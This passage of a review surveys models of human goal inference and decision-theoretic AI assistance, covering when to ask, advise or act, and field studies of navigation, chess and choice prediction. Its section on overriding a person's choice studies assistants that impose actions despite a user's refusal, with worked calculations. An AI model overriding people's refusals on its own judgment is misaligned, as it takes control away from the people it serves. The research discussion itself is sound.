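Language models quickly improved on the problems first used to argue for a planner. In 2023, GPT-4 failed on problems where keys open doors of a different colour. In the LIRAS experiments, GPT-4o's answers still had a correlation of only 0.11 with people's under a similar rule, but o3 reached 0.79, matching the planner. AutoToM and NIPE reported large gains over models that answered without extended reasoning, so those gains are a poor guide to how much a planner would add to a newer model.

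In the 2026 study of people rearranging building blocks, however, a planner that accounted for gravity still matched human judgments better than ChatGPT 5.0, the most recent language model prompted directly for judgments in any of these studies. In that task, as in those involving reusable keys and the search for objects, the observer has to work out what the person would have done if they had wanted something else. A planner always does this because its calculation requires it.

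Direct answers may also depend on familiar surroundings. DeepSeek-R1 answered 51.4% of MMToM-QA's goal questions correctly with ordinary names for rooms and objects, but only 24.5% in a version that replaced those names with letters. This is weak evidence, because the two figures come from different laboratories and different samples of questions, and o3-mini's scores changed much less. If the effect is real, some of the apparent goal inference is knowledge of where people usually keep things, which can mislead a model in an unusual kitchen.

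However, a planner's answers are only as good as the description of the situation it receives. LIRAS works on grids whose rules someone has spelled out, while a language model can attempt an answer from an untidy description that omits many of the rules. If the translation into the planner's input leaves out a locked door, the planner will calculate precise probabilities from an incorrect map. The two approaches can also be combined, and a language model strong enough to answer directly should write better code for a planner. The missing experiment would give the same recent language model the same scenes with and without a planner, and score both sets of answers against what the person was trying to do.

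## Deciding when and how to help

An assistant can be useful before it has worked out exactly what a person wants. In the kitchen example, the posterior was 0.69 that the woman had remembered the mug on the table and 0.12 that she still believed the mugs were all in the cupboard. A robot doesn't need to work out which is true, because handing her the mug from the table would help her in either case. Its decision should depend on the total probability that she wants a mug, 0.81, and on how much she would mind being handed one if she was only stretching her legs.

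### A shared task in which only one side knows the goal

In the assistance problem, a person and an assistant act in the same world and succeed or fail together, but only the person knows the goal. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, write it as a game for two players. Gori, Nioche and colleagues (2026), in *A decision-theoretic representation of assistive interfaces*, define the best assistant as the one with the policy

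π_A* = argmax E[r₁ + r₂ + … | π_U, π_A],

where π_U is the user's policy, π_A is the assistant's, and the rewards are the user's. The best policy therefore depends on how the person behaves, including how they respond to help.

Solving the game for both players at once is intractable in general and assumes that people reason more strategically than they probably do, so researchers usually fix a model of the person instead. The person's goal then becomes a hidden part of the state, and the assistant's problem becomes a partially observable MDP. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) proves that finding the best help is still PSPACE-complete even when every action has a predictable effect, which means no efficient general method is known. Working assistants therefore rely on approximations, some of which rule out whole kinds of help, such as asking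 a question.

### Asking or acting

Suppose that an assistant has to choose between helping with goal A and helping with goal B. Correct help saves the person 10 steps, and wrong help loses them 6. Asking costs 2 but settles the goal. If the posterior for A is p, helping with A saves on average

10p − 6(1 − p) = 16p − 6

steps. Asking first saves 10 − 2 = 8, whatever p is. Acting is better only if 16p − 6 > 8, which means p > 0.875.

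In the earlier grid example, one step east gave A a posterior of 0.88 with β = 1 and 0.73 with β = 0.5. With those posteriors, the choices are worth:

| Choice | Posterior 0.88 (β = 1) | Posterior 0.73 (β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Help with A | 8.1 | 5.7 |
| Ask first | 8 | 8 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

The assistant should act in the first case and ask in the second, although it has seen the same step.

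Overestimating β loses more steps than underestimating it. An assistant that assumes β = 1 when the true value is 0.5 will act without asking and save 5.7 steps on average, when asking would have saved 8. An assistant that assumes β = 0.5 when the true value is 1 will ask needlessly, but lose only about 0.1 steps. With these payoffs, an engineer who is unsure about β should assume that people are less reliable. Language models that overestimate how rational people are would make the mistake that loses more steps.

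Right and wrong help differ by 16 steps, so a question that takes 2 steps is worth asking whenever the assistant's chance of being wrong is more than one in eight. It should therefore be at least 0.875 confident before it helps without asking. If the person could undo wrong help and lose only 2 steps, that threshold would fall to 0.833. The assistant could also wait. After a second step east, the posterior for A would be 0.91 even with β = 0.5, and the assistant could act without asking, provided the delay hadn't used up too much of the saving.

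Software designers used this kind of reasoning long before the current generation of assistants. In 1999, Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, described LookOut, a program that read an incoming email and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something. Depending on that probability, it did nothing, asked, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. Acting beats doing nothing when the probability exceeds

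p* = loss / (loss + gain),

where the loss comes from unwanted help and the gain from wanted help. In the example above, p* is 6/16, or 0.375. The much higher threshold of 0.875 applies only because asking is also possible.

LookOut also did less when its inference was uncertain. If it detected that a message was about a meeting but could not determine the day, it showed the relevant week and left the rest to the user. Horvitz recommended doing less under uncertainty as a general principle, because users rarely have to undo a partial step in the right direction.

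### Assuming that the doubt will vanish

To value a question properly, an assistant has to work out how each possible answer would change its posterior and what it would do next. With many steps ahead, this calculation soon becomes too large. A common shortcut is to assume that the goal will become known straight after the next action. The assistant then picks

a* = argmin_a Σ_g P(g) · Q_g(s, a),

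where Q_g(s, a) is the expected cost of taking action a now and then doing whatever is best for goal g. Roboticists call this hindsight optimisation or QMDP. It is cheap because the assistant can plan for each goal separately.

An assistant that uses this shortcut never asks. In the example, suppose waiting one step reduces the possible saving from 10 to 9. If the goal will be known by then anyway, waiting is worth 9 and asking is worth 8, whatever the posterior is. Asking has no value because the assistant expects to learn the goal without it. Helping with A looks better than waiting only if its posterior exceeds about 0.94. If the posterior is lower and the person has paused to see what the assistant will do, neither of them will move.

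Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell defended the shortcut in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015), for robot arms that a person and a computer steer together. The person moves the controls continuously, so the assistant gets information without having to seek it. They also expected users to find constant questions frustrating. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017), a longer account by Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, adds that some goals are hard to state, such as exactly where to put an object down.

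The shortcut does let an assistant help with several goals at once. If a person is steering a fork towards one of several bites of food, the robot can turn the fork the right way and move it towards all of them. The usual alternative is to wait until one goal is probable enough before helping. In a feeding task, an assistant that waited helped for only 31% of the time and took 29.4 seconds on average to start helping. Helping with several goals at once works only while the goals require similar actions. Once the fork is directly between two bites, moving it towards one moves it away from the other.

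Gori and colleagues describe a cursor assistant that does almost the reverse. The user presses left or right to reach a target, and the assistant chooses how far the cursor jumps. It picks the jump that should make the user's next press most informative about the target. The assistant can therefore learn the target without interrupting the user to ask, which avoids the frustration that Javdani and colleagues feared.

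### Acting to be understood

People who know that someone is watching often make their goals easier to infer. Suppose a person on the grid wants to reach C, four steps east and four steps north, and the observer is undecided between C and A. Going north first and going east first are equally efficient, but with β = 1 and equal priors, a first step north raises the observer's posterior for C to 0.82, while a first step east lowers it to 0.38. A person who wants the observer to recognize the goal should therefore go north first.

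Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, turned this into a model. A person who is *doing* a task follows the softmax choice rule. A person who is *showing* it chooses a route according to what an observer would conclude from it:

P_show(route | R) ∝ P_observer(R | route)^α.

R is the true reward, and α sets how strongly the person favours the clearest routes. The observer in this formula does ordinary inverse planning and assumes the person is only doing the task.

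In the first of two experiments, 60 people moved around a grid with three possible goals. The "doing" group earned a bonus for reaching the right goal. The "showing" group earned a bonus based on how well a partner, who didn't know the goal, did after seeing their moves. For two of the goals, the model predicted which side the showing group would enter from. They entered from that side in 1.82 of three rounds on average, compared with 1.05 for the doing group, even though arriving at the goal would have identified it anyway. For the third goal, the model predicted no difference, but the showing group swerved more often on the way. After seeing the results, Ho and colleagues suggested that they did this so that the last stretch would point directly at the goal.

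In the second experiment, described at the start, some tiles took away points. People who were showing went back over tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for people who were doing. Walking back and forth over a coloured tile is a good way to signal that it is safe. This helps explain why the algorithm learned more from the routes of people who were showing, although it was not designed to account for showing.

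This result depends partly on the game, which did not penalize extra steps. In a task that penalized every step, an observer who assumed the person was only doing the task would take the same loop as a sign of poor planning. Ho, Cushman and colleagues later stressed that a pause or a repetition communicates something only if both sides understand that the person intends it to. Gori and colleagues point out that an assistant designed to treat the person as part of its surroundings, which always react in the same way, can't represent someone who is acting to teach it.

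People can also tell an assistant what they want. In a cooperative teaching game, *Show or Tell?* (2020) found that teaching in words suffered more than teaching by demonstration when the teacher and learner perceived different things, but that demonstrations were less likely to convey fine distinctions. An assistant that learns from both can use each to make up for the other's weakness.

### Combining actions with ambiguous instructions

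"Can you pass me the red key?" is a poor instruction when there are three red keys. The person's movements may make it clear enough. Cooperative language-guided inverse plan search, or CLIPS, is the method that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues developed for such cases. It assumes that the person behaves as follows:

1. They work out a joint plan for themselves and the assistant, and expect the assistant to follow its part.
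2. They carry out their own part according to the softmax choice rule.
3. Now and then they mention a few important actions from the plan, since spelling out all of it would take too long.

A language model estimates how likely the person's words would be as a way of expressing those actions. The posterior then combines both kinds of evidence:

P(goal | actions, words) ∝ P(goal) · P(actions | plan) · P(words | plan).

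The assistant must leave its own actions out of this calculation. Otherwise, if it hasn't moved yet, it would treat its own idleness as evidence that the person needs no help, because under a joint plan for a goal that needed its help, it would have moved by now. It would then continue to do nothing.

The researchers wrote 30 problems, each with four possible goals, in the game with keys, doors and gems, and 25 in a simulated household. They asked 100 people to judge the game problems, which gave 50 judgments per problem. The table shows results for the game.

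| Method | Probability given to the true goal | Share of useful options chosen | Length of the resulting plan (CLIPS = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Instruction only | 0.55 | 0.83 | 1.26 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.40 | 1.68 |
| Literal reading of the instruction | – | 0.54 | 1.55 |
| GPT-4V asked directly | 0.29 | 0.37 | – |
| People | 0.67 | 0.85 | – |

Inferring the goal from actions alone was little better than guessing among the four gems. The instruction alone was more useful, but using both was clearly better than using either alone. CLIPS could also give help the person hadn't explicitly asked for. When a player asked for one red key but needed two to reach the gem, it fetched both. In the household setting, someone put three plates on the table and asked for "the forks and knives", and the assistant had to infer that they wanted three of each. There CLIPS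 gave the true goal a probability of 0.63 using both sources, compared with 0.37 from the instruction alone and 0.25 from actions alone.

CLIPS's goal inferences correlated with those of real people at 0.93, which is good evidence that it interprets instructions much as people do. The plan lengths are weaker evidence because they come from a simulated person who followed exactly the kind of joint plan that CLIPS assumes, in problems the researchers wrote to make context matter. GPT-4V was an early model that could read images, and it received only the last frame of each animation, so its score is little evidence of how newer models would do.

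CLIPS chooses its help with the shortcut, so it can't ask which key the person meant. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that asking clarifying questions would require the assistant to plan over its own future beliefs. CLIPS can still hedge, as it did when it was asked to unlock a red door and there were two. It chose the one that led to two of the possible gems.

### Advice that people may reject

Many assistants can only make suggestions, which is safe under some assumptions. *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (Fern and Tadepalli, 2010) studies people who accept help when it is useful and can easily ignore it otherwise. Javdani and colleagues note that, with such people, there is a limit to how much a simple greedy assistant can lose.

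Good advice can still do harm if the person follows only part of it. *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) gives an example with two forks. Going left at the first fork earns 0.5 and ends the task. Going right leads to a second fork, where right earns 1 and left loses 1, so the best route is right twice. An inexperienced user would go left at the first fork, which is sensible for someone who would have to guess at the second.

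Now let an assistant recommend the best route, and let the user accept each suggestion with probability α. The expected result is

(1 − α)/2 + α².

This is 0.74 when α = 0.8 but 0.44 when α = 0.25, which is less than the user would have earned alone. Some users follow the advice to the second fork but don't get through it. The advice helps only if α is above one half. Below that, a better assistant would recommend the safe left turn, even though turning left isn't the best move for someone who follows every suggestion.

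Dieckow and Murena proved that an assistant that knows how a user acts and how often they accept suggestions can always do at least as well as the user would alone. They then built an assistant that estimates both as it goes. In a small simulated grid, when users accepted no more than 30% of suggestions, it clearly beat an assistant that always recommended the best move. It did about as well as one that knew the user's true behaviour. The most damaging error was overestimating how often users would accept suggestions. In another test, users accepted less advice over time, and the assistant learned to save its suggestions for when they mattered.

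In that model, acceptance need not depend on whether the advice looks good to the user. De Peuter and Kaski (2023), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, assume that it does. Their simulated user first picks an action by the softmax rule, then compares it with the suggestion and switches with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β₂[Q(suggestion) − Q(own choice)])).

The user's biases affect the Q values, so a biased user may reject excellent advice. The assistant does not initially know the user's goals or biases and infers both from the user's responses. Its planning also accounts for what it would learn from each response, so it can choose a suggestion partly because different kinds of users would respond to it differently.

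One task was to plan a day trip by choosing from 100 sights. About half of the simulated users had an anchoring bias and would not consider adding any sight more than 500 metres from their current route. De Peuter and Kaski compared their assistant, which gave advice, with others that took over the planning after watching the user or asking about their preferences. After 18 interactions, users who received advice had significantly better trips than those with any of the other assistants. The advising assistant also did better when it inferred whether a user had the bias than when it assumed that everyone did or that nobody did.

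In a second task, simulated users managed a shop's stock while over- or underestimating demand. They earned 123.7 alone and 185.5 with advice. An assistant that watched them and then took over earned at most 165.6, and one that knew their true rewards and made every decision itself earned 187.6. De Peuter and Kaski think advice did well mainly because users ignored bad suggestions, whereas a bad automatic decision always took effect. That advantage depends on users recognising bad advice, which these users could usually do.

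### Proposals that people can evaluate

A programmer who rejects a large rewrite of their code may think it is bad, or may not have time to check it. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, model both reasons. In their experiments, the chance that a user accepts a proposal is

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ[ΔV − ρ · d²])).

ΔV is how much the proposal would improve things by the user's own standards, and d is how far it departs from what they have now. ρ measures how hard the user finds it to evaluate changes, and κ how decisively they respond. To see what follows, take κ = 1 and two invented programmers, one patient (ρ = 0.1) and one hurried (ρ = 0.3):

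| Proposal | Patient programmer accepts | Hurried programmer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Small edit (ΔV = 1, d = 1) | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Large rewrite (ΔV = 4, d = 4) | 0.92 | 0.31 |

If the assistant initially thinks the two types are equally likely, a rejected rewrite raises the probability that the programmer is hurried from 0.50 to 0.89, while a rejected small edit raises it only to 0.53. The assistant can therefore learn a lot from a rejected proposal. Zhu and colleagues proved more generally that if the difficulty of evaluating a proposal grows faster with its size than its value does, the proposal that reveals most about ρ is always one the user is more likely to reject than accept.

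They tested this with simulated users and an assistant that looks two proposals ahead. In one task, the user wanted to reach the end of one of four branches, and the assistant didn't know which. When proposals were hard to evaluate, the assistant succeeded in 51.5% of runs, compared with 21.5% for one that had the same model of the user but looked only one proposal ahead. When proposals were easy to evaluate, looking two proposals ahead brought no benefit.

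The other task isolated the value of learning. The assistant could make two proposals and use the first to find out which of two goals the user preferred. It did so every time and reached the preferred goal in 81.5% of runs. A second assistant also looked two proposals ahead, but calculated as if the user's first response wouldn't change its beliefs. It never tried to find out the user's preference, and succeeded in 55.5% of runs. This assistant assumed its uncertainty would last, while the shortcut assumes it will vanish, and neither assumption gives an assistant a reason to seek information.

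The benefit to the user was smaller than those percentages suggest. The preferred goal was worth 5 and the other 4, so average results rose only from 4.54 to 4.73. The simulated users followed the acceptance formula exactly. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that distance may be a poor measure of difficulty in real tasks, where a short change to code that many other parts depend on can be harder to check than a long change elsewhere.

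### Overriding a person's choice

Another version of the day-trip assistant could change the itinerary itself. It could add a distant sight that an anchored user would have refused to consider, and it beat all the rival assistants after only eight interactions. In the stock task, however, an assistant that could act directly earned 175.0, less than the 185.5 earned with advice alone. De Peuter and Kaski point out that users can't stop this kind of assistant when it makes a bad decision.

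How much control a person keeps depends on the design of the interface as well as on the assistant's decisions. Gori and colleagues distinguish several kinds of assistance:

- In delegation, the user and the assistant can both carry out the same step.
- In augmentation, the assistant can bring about something that the user couldn't, such as displaying suggested words above a keyboard.
- In modulation, everything the user does passes through the assistant. The software that turns hand movements into cursor movements is an everyday example.

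Users can correct a delegated step themselves, but under modulation even their corrections pass through the assistant. Gori and colleagues also define an assistant as adaptive only if past interactions change its policy, so a neural network that never changes after training isn't adaptive, even if its responses seem personal. They illustrate their framework with simulated users, so the framework clarifies designers' options but doesn't show which ones people would prefer. Javdani and colleagues cite research in which users often preferred to keep more control rather than let a robot take over completely.

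The case for overriding someone depends heavily on how biased the assistant thinks they are. In the earlier choice between A and B, the posterior for A was 0.73. Suppose that asking is no use because people are unaware of their own biases, and that the person always rejects bad advice and accepts good advice with probability q. Advising A then saves 10 · 0.73 · q steps on average, while imposing it saves 5.7. If q is 0.9, advice saves 6.6 steps and is the better option. If q is 0.5, advice saves only 3.7, and the assistant should impose A.

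The assumed bias also affects how much the assistant learns from a refusal. If the assistant advises A and the person says no, the posterior for A falls to 0.21 when q is 0.9, and the assistant should drop the idea. When q is 0.5, the posterior falls only to 0.57, and imposing A would still save 3.2 steps on average. An assistant that mistakes a preference for a bias will therefore override people more often and learn less from their objections.

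Behaviour alone can't correct this mistake, because a different combination of goals and biases can always explain the same refusal. Gori and colleagues mention that an assistant might maximise a user's long-term reward to compensate for the user's tendency to favour the short term. For Alice, who set out for the vegetarian café and ended up in the doughnut shop, that could mean steering her down another street. But if she had changed her mind, the assistant would be thwarting her. Beth, who foresees the temptation, could ask for the detour before she sets out, and the assistant would be following her instruction instead of its own guess about her weaknesses.

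## Whether laboratory findings hold in everyday tasks

An assistant's choice between asking, advising and overriding depends on a model of the person. Most of these models come from mazes, board games and simulated users. When researchers say that one of them works, they may mean any of three things:

1. It matches what observers think. The food-truck model agrees with onlookers about which lunch a student wants, but no student in that story was actually hungry.
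2. It predicts what people do, such as the next move of a four-in-a-row player.
3. It predicts what people do in a task that played no part in building or fitting it.

Passing one test is little evidence that a model will pass the others. For example, the naïve utility calculus accurately describes how onlookers interpret other people's actions, even though people are poor maximisers of utility. Ho and Griffiths want models for engineers to be accurate and generalisable, criteria that roughly match the second and third tests. Engineers sometimes ask them for the latest model of human behaviour that they can plug into a control system, and in 2021 they answered that no such model existed.

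Tests also differ in how new the task is. The route model fitted to Pittsburgh taxi drivers predicted thousands of trips that were not used to fit it, but these were trips by the same drivers in the same city. A stricter test would apply the same fitted weights to a different city or to a task other than driving.

### Taxi drivers calling out a route

London's licensed taxi drivers memorize a network of more than 26,000 streets. Even two options at each of 30 streets would give over a billion possible sequences. In *Expert navigators deploy rational complexity-based decision precaching for large-scale real-world planning*, Fernandez Velasco, Griesbauer and colleagues (2025) studied how these drivers plan routes. Forty-three drivers heard a starting point and a destination, thought in silence, and then called out each street and turn.

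*London taxi drivers have specialised human mental strategies* (Champalimaud Foundation, 2025) reports on 315 routes planned by London taxi drivers. The researchers inferred what the drivers had considered, and when, from the silence before the first street and the pauses between streets. The drivers apparently settled the complicated junctions first, including distant ones, and then filled in the streets between them, rather than planning street by street from the start.

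This differs from the spider game, in which players preferred to work forwards even when the order made no difference. Those players could also start at the far end when the large gains and losses were there, so both studies suggest that people look first at what matters most. But the drivers already knew the map, while the players had to uncover theirs. A model with a built-in preference for working forwards may therefore describe a newcomer to a city accurately but not someone who knows it well.

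A companion analysis, Griesbauer, Fernandez Velasco and colleagues (2025), in *London taxi drivers exploit neighbourhood boundaries for hierarchical route planning*, looked at 3,398 pauses between streets, which averaged 1.8 seconds. Converted to percentages, the estimated effects are:

| Feature of the street | Pause before naming it |
|---|---|
| The driver has to turn into it | 14% longer |
| It is a main road | 9% longer |
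| Each additional street left before the destination | 1% longer |
| It forms the boundary of a district | 8% shorter |
| It is in Soho, the most clearly bounded district | 15% shorter |

The difference between drivers' first and last pauses was about the same on a 30-street route as on a three-street one. If drivers had searched ahead street by street, they should have been much slower at the start of the longer route. Griesbauer and colleagues conclude that drivers mostly plan hierarchically, choosing districts first and then streets within them, and that boundary streets come to mind quickly because drivers have already chosen them.

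Earlier evidence for hierarchical planning came from small artificial environments. In one experiment with an invented subway, people were slower at stations on the boundary between lines, but London taxi drivers were faster at streets on the boundary between districts. The taxi data therefore support hierarchical planning but reverse one of the main effects used as evidence for it. Griesbauer and colleagues suggest that the boundary stations also offered more ways to continue, whereas a street can separate two districts without adding any options. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

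It is less certain what drivers were doing during the silence. Daniel McNamee, a senior author of the first study, told the Champalimaud Foundation that drivers who think a route through in this way are then much faster at calling it out. But Griesbauer and colleagues found no sign that drivers who thought for longer at first were faster afterwards. They left the initial silences, which averaged 13.8 seconds, out of their main analysis because some included other things, such as questions about the address. Both studies had 43 drivers and 315 initial silences, so they probably used the same recordings. Drivers' later speed may depend more on what they think about than on how long they think, but the length of a silence is weak evidence of what they were thinking about.

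The task also resembled an exam more than a working day. The drivers ignored traffic and imagined that it was 11 o'clock on a Monday morning. Their training schools teach them to stretch a cotton thread across the map between two points and pick intermediate goals along it, which may encourage the kind of planning that the studies found. People without this training may plan quite differently.

### Walking out one way and back another

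*Vector-based Pedestrian Navigation in Cities* (Bongiorno, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) analyses 552,478 walks by 14,380 people in Boston and San Francisco. A phone app recorded their movements over a year, and the researchers set them no planning task. People usually took a longer route than necessary. The excess grew with the distance between start and destination, but only slightly beyond about one kilometre.

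Walkers' routes differed significantly when the start and destination changed places, both for individuals who repeated a trip and for different people's trips pooled together. Random errors in judging street lengths could explain why longer trips stray further from the shortest route, because more streets mean more errors. But such errors don't depend on the direction of travel, so over many trips, people who take the route that seems shortest should favour the same streets both ways.

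Bongiorno and colleagues therefore proposed that people try to keep pointing towards the destination. In their model, the cost of a route is

Σᵢ |θᵢ| · lᵢ,

where lᵢ is the length of a street and θᵢ is the angle between that street and the straight line to the destination. The model then adds random error, as before.

Suppose the destination is three blocks east and one block north, and each block is 100 metres long. A walker who goes north first has a penalty of 1.25 radians × 100 metres, or 125, for the first block and none after that, because the next street leads straight to the destination. A walker who goes east first and turns north at the last corner has a penalty of 32 + 46 + 79 = 157, because the destination is further to the side at each junction. Going north first is therefore better. On the way home, under the same rule, the walker goes south first and then west, along different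 streets. Every route is 400 metres long, so a walker who cared only about distance would have no preference.

The researchers checked which model gave each recorded walk a higher probability. The direction model did so for 68% of walks between points 150 metres apart, but for only 53% at one kilometre, where chance would give 50%. They suggest that people use direction when a detour would be short and think harder about distance when it would be long. Carlo Ratti, the senior author, says in MIT's *How the brain navigates cities* that the simple method is "close enough to the shortest path". Resource rationality predicts this trade-off, but the recordings show only where people went, so the direction model's shrinking advantage is indirect evidence that people change strategy.

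The data also leave out hills, shade, crowds and the reason for the walk. Hills could easily make someone come back a different way, although the pattern appeared in both cities. *Wayfinding in pairs* suggests that people were not simply strolling. Its participants planned routes through a real environment with instructions to minimise time and distance, and the shortest routes were still not the most popular.

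The pedestrians' routes consistently began with a shorter straight stretch than the shortest routes did, whereas some laboratory experiments had suggested that people prefer to start with a long one.

The result matters for goal inference because the deviations follow a pattern. Suppose that goal A is the destination in the example, goal B is four blocks north, and people bound for either one always set off north. The first step is no evidence for either goal, so with equal priors the posterior for A should stay at 0.50. An observer who uses the softmax choice rule, with a cost of 1 per block and β = 1, lowers it to 0.38, because the rule assumes that someone bound for A was equally likely to go east. As with the short-sighted people in the corridor, adjusting β doesn't solve the problem.

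The fitted amount of random error in the direction model was nearly the same in Boston (0.44), where the streets are irregular, and San Francisco (0.42), where they form a grid. This is some evidence that the model could transfer between cities, but Bongiorno and colleagues fitted each city separately and did not use Boston's values to predict walks in San Francisco.

### When chess players stop to think

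Players of the spider game inspected more when inspecting was worth more, but the experimenters set both the rewards and the price of a click. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, by Russek and colleagues, tested the same idea in 12.5 million games that people played for their own reasons.

The researchers used a chess program to measure the benefit of thinking. They ran it once with a very shallow search and once with a search 15 levels deep, then calculated how much the deeper search's move improved the probability of winning over the shallow search's move. When both searches chose the same move, they counted the benefit as zero.

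Players thought for longer when thinking helped more. As the benefit of thinking rose from zero to 0.4, average thinking time rose by about 0.67 seconds in one-minute games and 6.7 seconds in ten-minute games, roughly 1% of the starting clock in each case. Players also slowed down when the obvious move was the best one but they could not have been sure of it. *Separable cognitive and motor decline tracked across adult life-span for goal-directed navigation* similarly reports that the time people spend studying a map depends on how hard the route is, not only on the map's size.

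These are averages over hundreds of millions of moves. Within a single player's game, the rank correlation between thinking time and benefit was mostly between 0.1 and 0.2, so an assistant that treated one long pause as a sign of a hard decision would often be wrong. The correlation was higher for stronger players, but Russek and colleagues call the difference modest.

Russek and colleagues add most to the argument over resource rationality by independently measuring how much time spent thinking reduces a player's chance of winning. They compared how often players won from equally good positions with different amounts of time left. Losing ten seconds hurts more when little time remains, and the harm from a long think grows faster than its length. A player who weighed this harm properly would think longer about more valuable decisions, but by smaller and smaller increments, and the real players'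 thinking times followed that curve. The researchers needed one adjustable scale factor to convert their calculation into average thinking times, so the shape of the curve is better evidence than the predicted times themselves.

The players also departed from the ideal in ways that matter for prediction. The best policy depends on the position, the time left and the benefit of thinking, but even when all three were equal, players took different amounts of time in games with different time limits. They were also slowest when a moderate amount of time remained, whereas the ideal player would speed up steadily. Perhaps they learn a pace for each type of game and adjust it only partly. The laboratory finding that people adjust their thinking to how much it helps therefore holds in chess, but the spider model's constant penalty per computation does not fit the game.

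### Predictions learned from thousands of choices

A modeller can collect many decisions and train a neural network to find the pattern, instead of starting from a theory of planning. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) did this for choices between two gambles in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*. Their dataset has 9,831 pairs of gambles (usually quoted as 10,000), more than 30 times as many as the largest earlier dataset.

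The researchers used networks to search whole families of theories. In expected utility theory, for example, people multiply the subjective value of each payoff by its probability and add up the results. The theory does not specify how subjective value depends on money, so the researchers used a network to learn the best curve. Prospect theory adds a second curve for how people distort probabilities. The least constrained network could use any information about either gamble in any way. The table shows how often each model favoured the same gamble as most participants, on pairs of gambles not used in training.

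| Model | Agreement with the majority |
|---|---|
| Expected utility, learned curve | 81.4% |
| Prospect theory, learned curves | 82.3% |
| Mixture of classic theories | 84.2% |
| Unconstrained network | 84.8% |

A model with no constraints on its form, fitted to nearly 10,000 problems, scored only 3.4 percentage points higher on this measure than a theory with roots going back almost 300 years. The gaps between models were clearer when the researchers scored predicted choice probabilities instead of predicted majority choices. The largest improvement came from letting the value of one gamble depend on the other. If everyday choices work the same way, an assistant that infers how much someone values an option from one choice may misjudge it when the alternatives change.

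The amount of data also affected which theory looked best. A later version of prospect theory performed better than the original when given only as much data as earlier experiments had, but the original performed better on the full dataset. A psychologist working with a few dozen gambles could therefore have reached the wrong conclusion even if the experiment was sound.

This is a modest test of transfer. The models predicted choices between new pairs of gambles, and the main results held up in a second set of 1,000 pairs with new participants, but everyone was still choosing between two gambles on a screen. Even a change of participants can matter. When one gamble was better in every respect, the online participants came closer to choosing at random than the theories allow, possibly because they weren't paying attention. If so, a network trained on their choices would learn the effects of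 inattention and predict them even for people who are paying attention.

Srivastava and Sifar (2022), in *Over precise predictions cannot identify good choice models*, find it suspicious that some models explain over 90% of the variance in risky choices, given how random those choices are. The fit may be this high partly because the models usually predict the share of a group that picks each option. If 70% of people choose gamble A, a model that predicts 70% has no error, yet it can guess only 70% of individual choices correctly. An AI assistant usually has to predict one person's choices. Peterson and colleagues also adjusted their mixture model to individuals, and its average squared error on new choices was 0.058, compared with 0.063 for prospect theory adjusted in the same way.

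A neural network can be useful even to someone who doesn't want to rely on its predictions. Ho and Griffiths describe work on more than ten million judgments about whom a self-driving car should hit in an unavoidable crash. The researchers used a network to find where a simpler model failed, added the missing feature, and repeated this until the simpler model predicted about as well as the network. An engineer can see the added features and consider whether they make sense in a new setting.

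Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, covers a much wider range of tasks. They trained one of Meta's Llama language models on written records of 160 psychology experiments, with over 60,000 participants and ten million choices. It predicted the behavior of new participants better than existing cognitive models did. It also predicted behavior well when a familiar task had a new cover story, when a task's structure changed, and when the kind of task was absent from its training. Those last three tests come closer to real transfer than anything in the gambling study.

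Critics, including the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers, replied that a model can predict people's choices without working at all as people do. In their memory tests, Centaur recalled strings of digits far longer than any person could. This matters when an engineer wants to know why someone chose badly, because a model without human memory limits may lead to the wrong explanation. The objection matters less for predicting the next choice, provided that the situation resembles the training experiments, but a person in a kitchen hasn't been given the written instructions that begin a psychology experiment.

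### What control buys

Russek and colleagues argue for studying natural tasks because simple experiments usually test only a few levels of benefit from thinking, assume how demanding it is, and end before anyone becomes an expert. Another reason is that a designed task can link two factors that vary separately in everyday life, as the invented subway illustrates. People may also bring a sensible habit to a new game where it doesn't work well, as may have happened with reflexive pruning.

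Kuperwajs and colleagues credit simple tasks with much of the progress in understanding how people plan, because researchers can work out exactly what each theory predicts. Simple tasks also let the experimenter assign the goal. By contrast, in the pedestrian data a walk ended wherever someone paused for more than five minutes, so a coffee stop on the way to the station could count as the destination. The recordings also blurred both ends of each walk by up to 100 metres to protect privacy. This does little harm to a study of routes, but a study of goal inference has no record of people's actual goals to check its inferences against.

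Even a controlled experiment can be hard to interpret. In the two-step task, the most influential experiment on planning, a person's first choice usually leads to one pair of options but occasionally to another, and choosing from that pair may earn money. Suppose someone reaches the less likely pair and earns a reward. A planner should then change their first choice, because the other one usually leads to that pair, while someone acting from habit repeats the original choice. Researchers long used this difference to separate planning from habit. Kuperwajs and colleagues recount later arguments that a sophisticated form of habit can imitate planning, and that people who plan with a mistaken idea of the task can look habitual.

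Four-in-a-row and chess are a useful middle ground between laboratory tasks and everyday ones. Their rules are exact, the players' aim is known, and millions of people play them by choice. They are still poor models of everyday tasks such as cooking, which has no agreed rules and where the aim can change partway through.

### Whether a person's limits travel with them

An assistant that has learned how far ahead someone plans at work could reasonably use that estimate when the same person cooks dinner only if planning depth is a fairly stable trait. The taxi, pedestrian and chess studies did not observe the same people in a different kind of task, but they and the earlier experiments give some reasons for caution.

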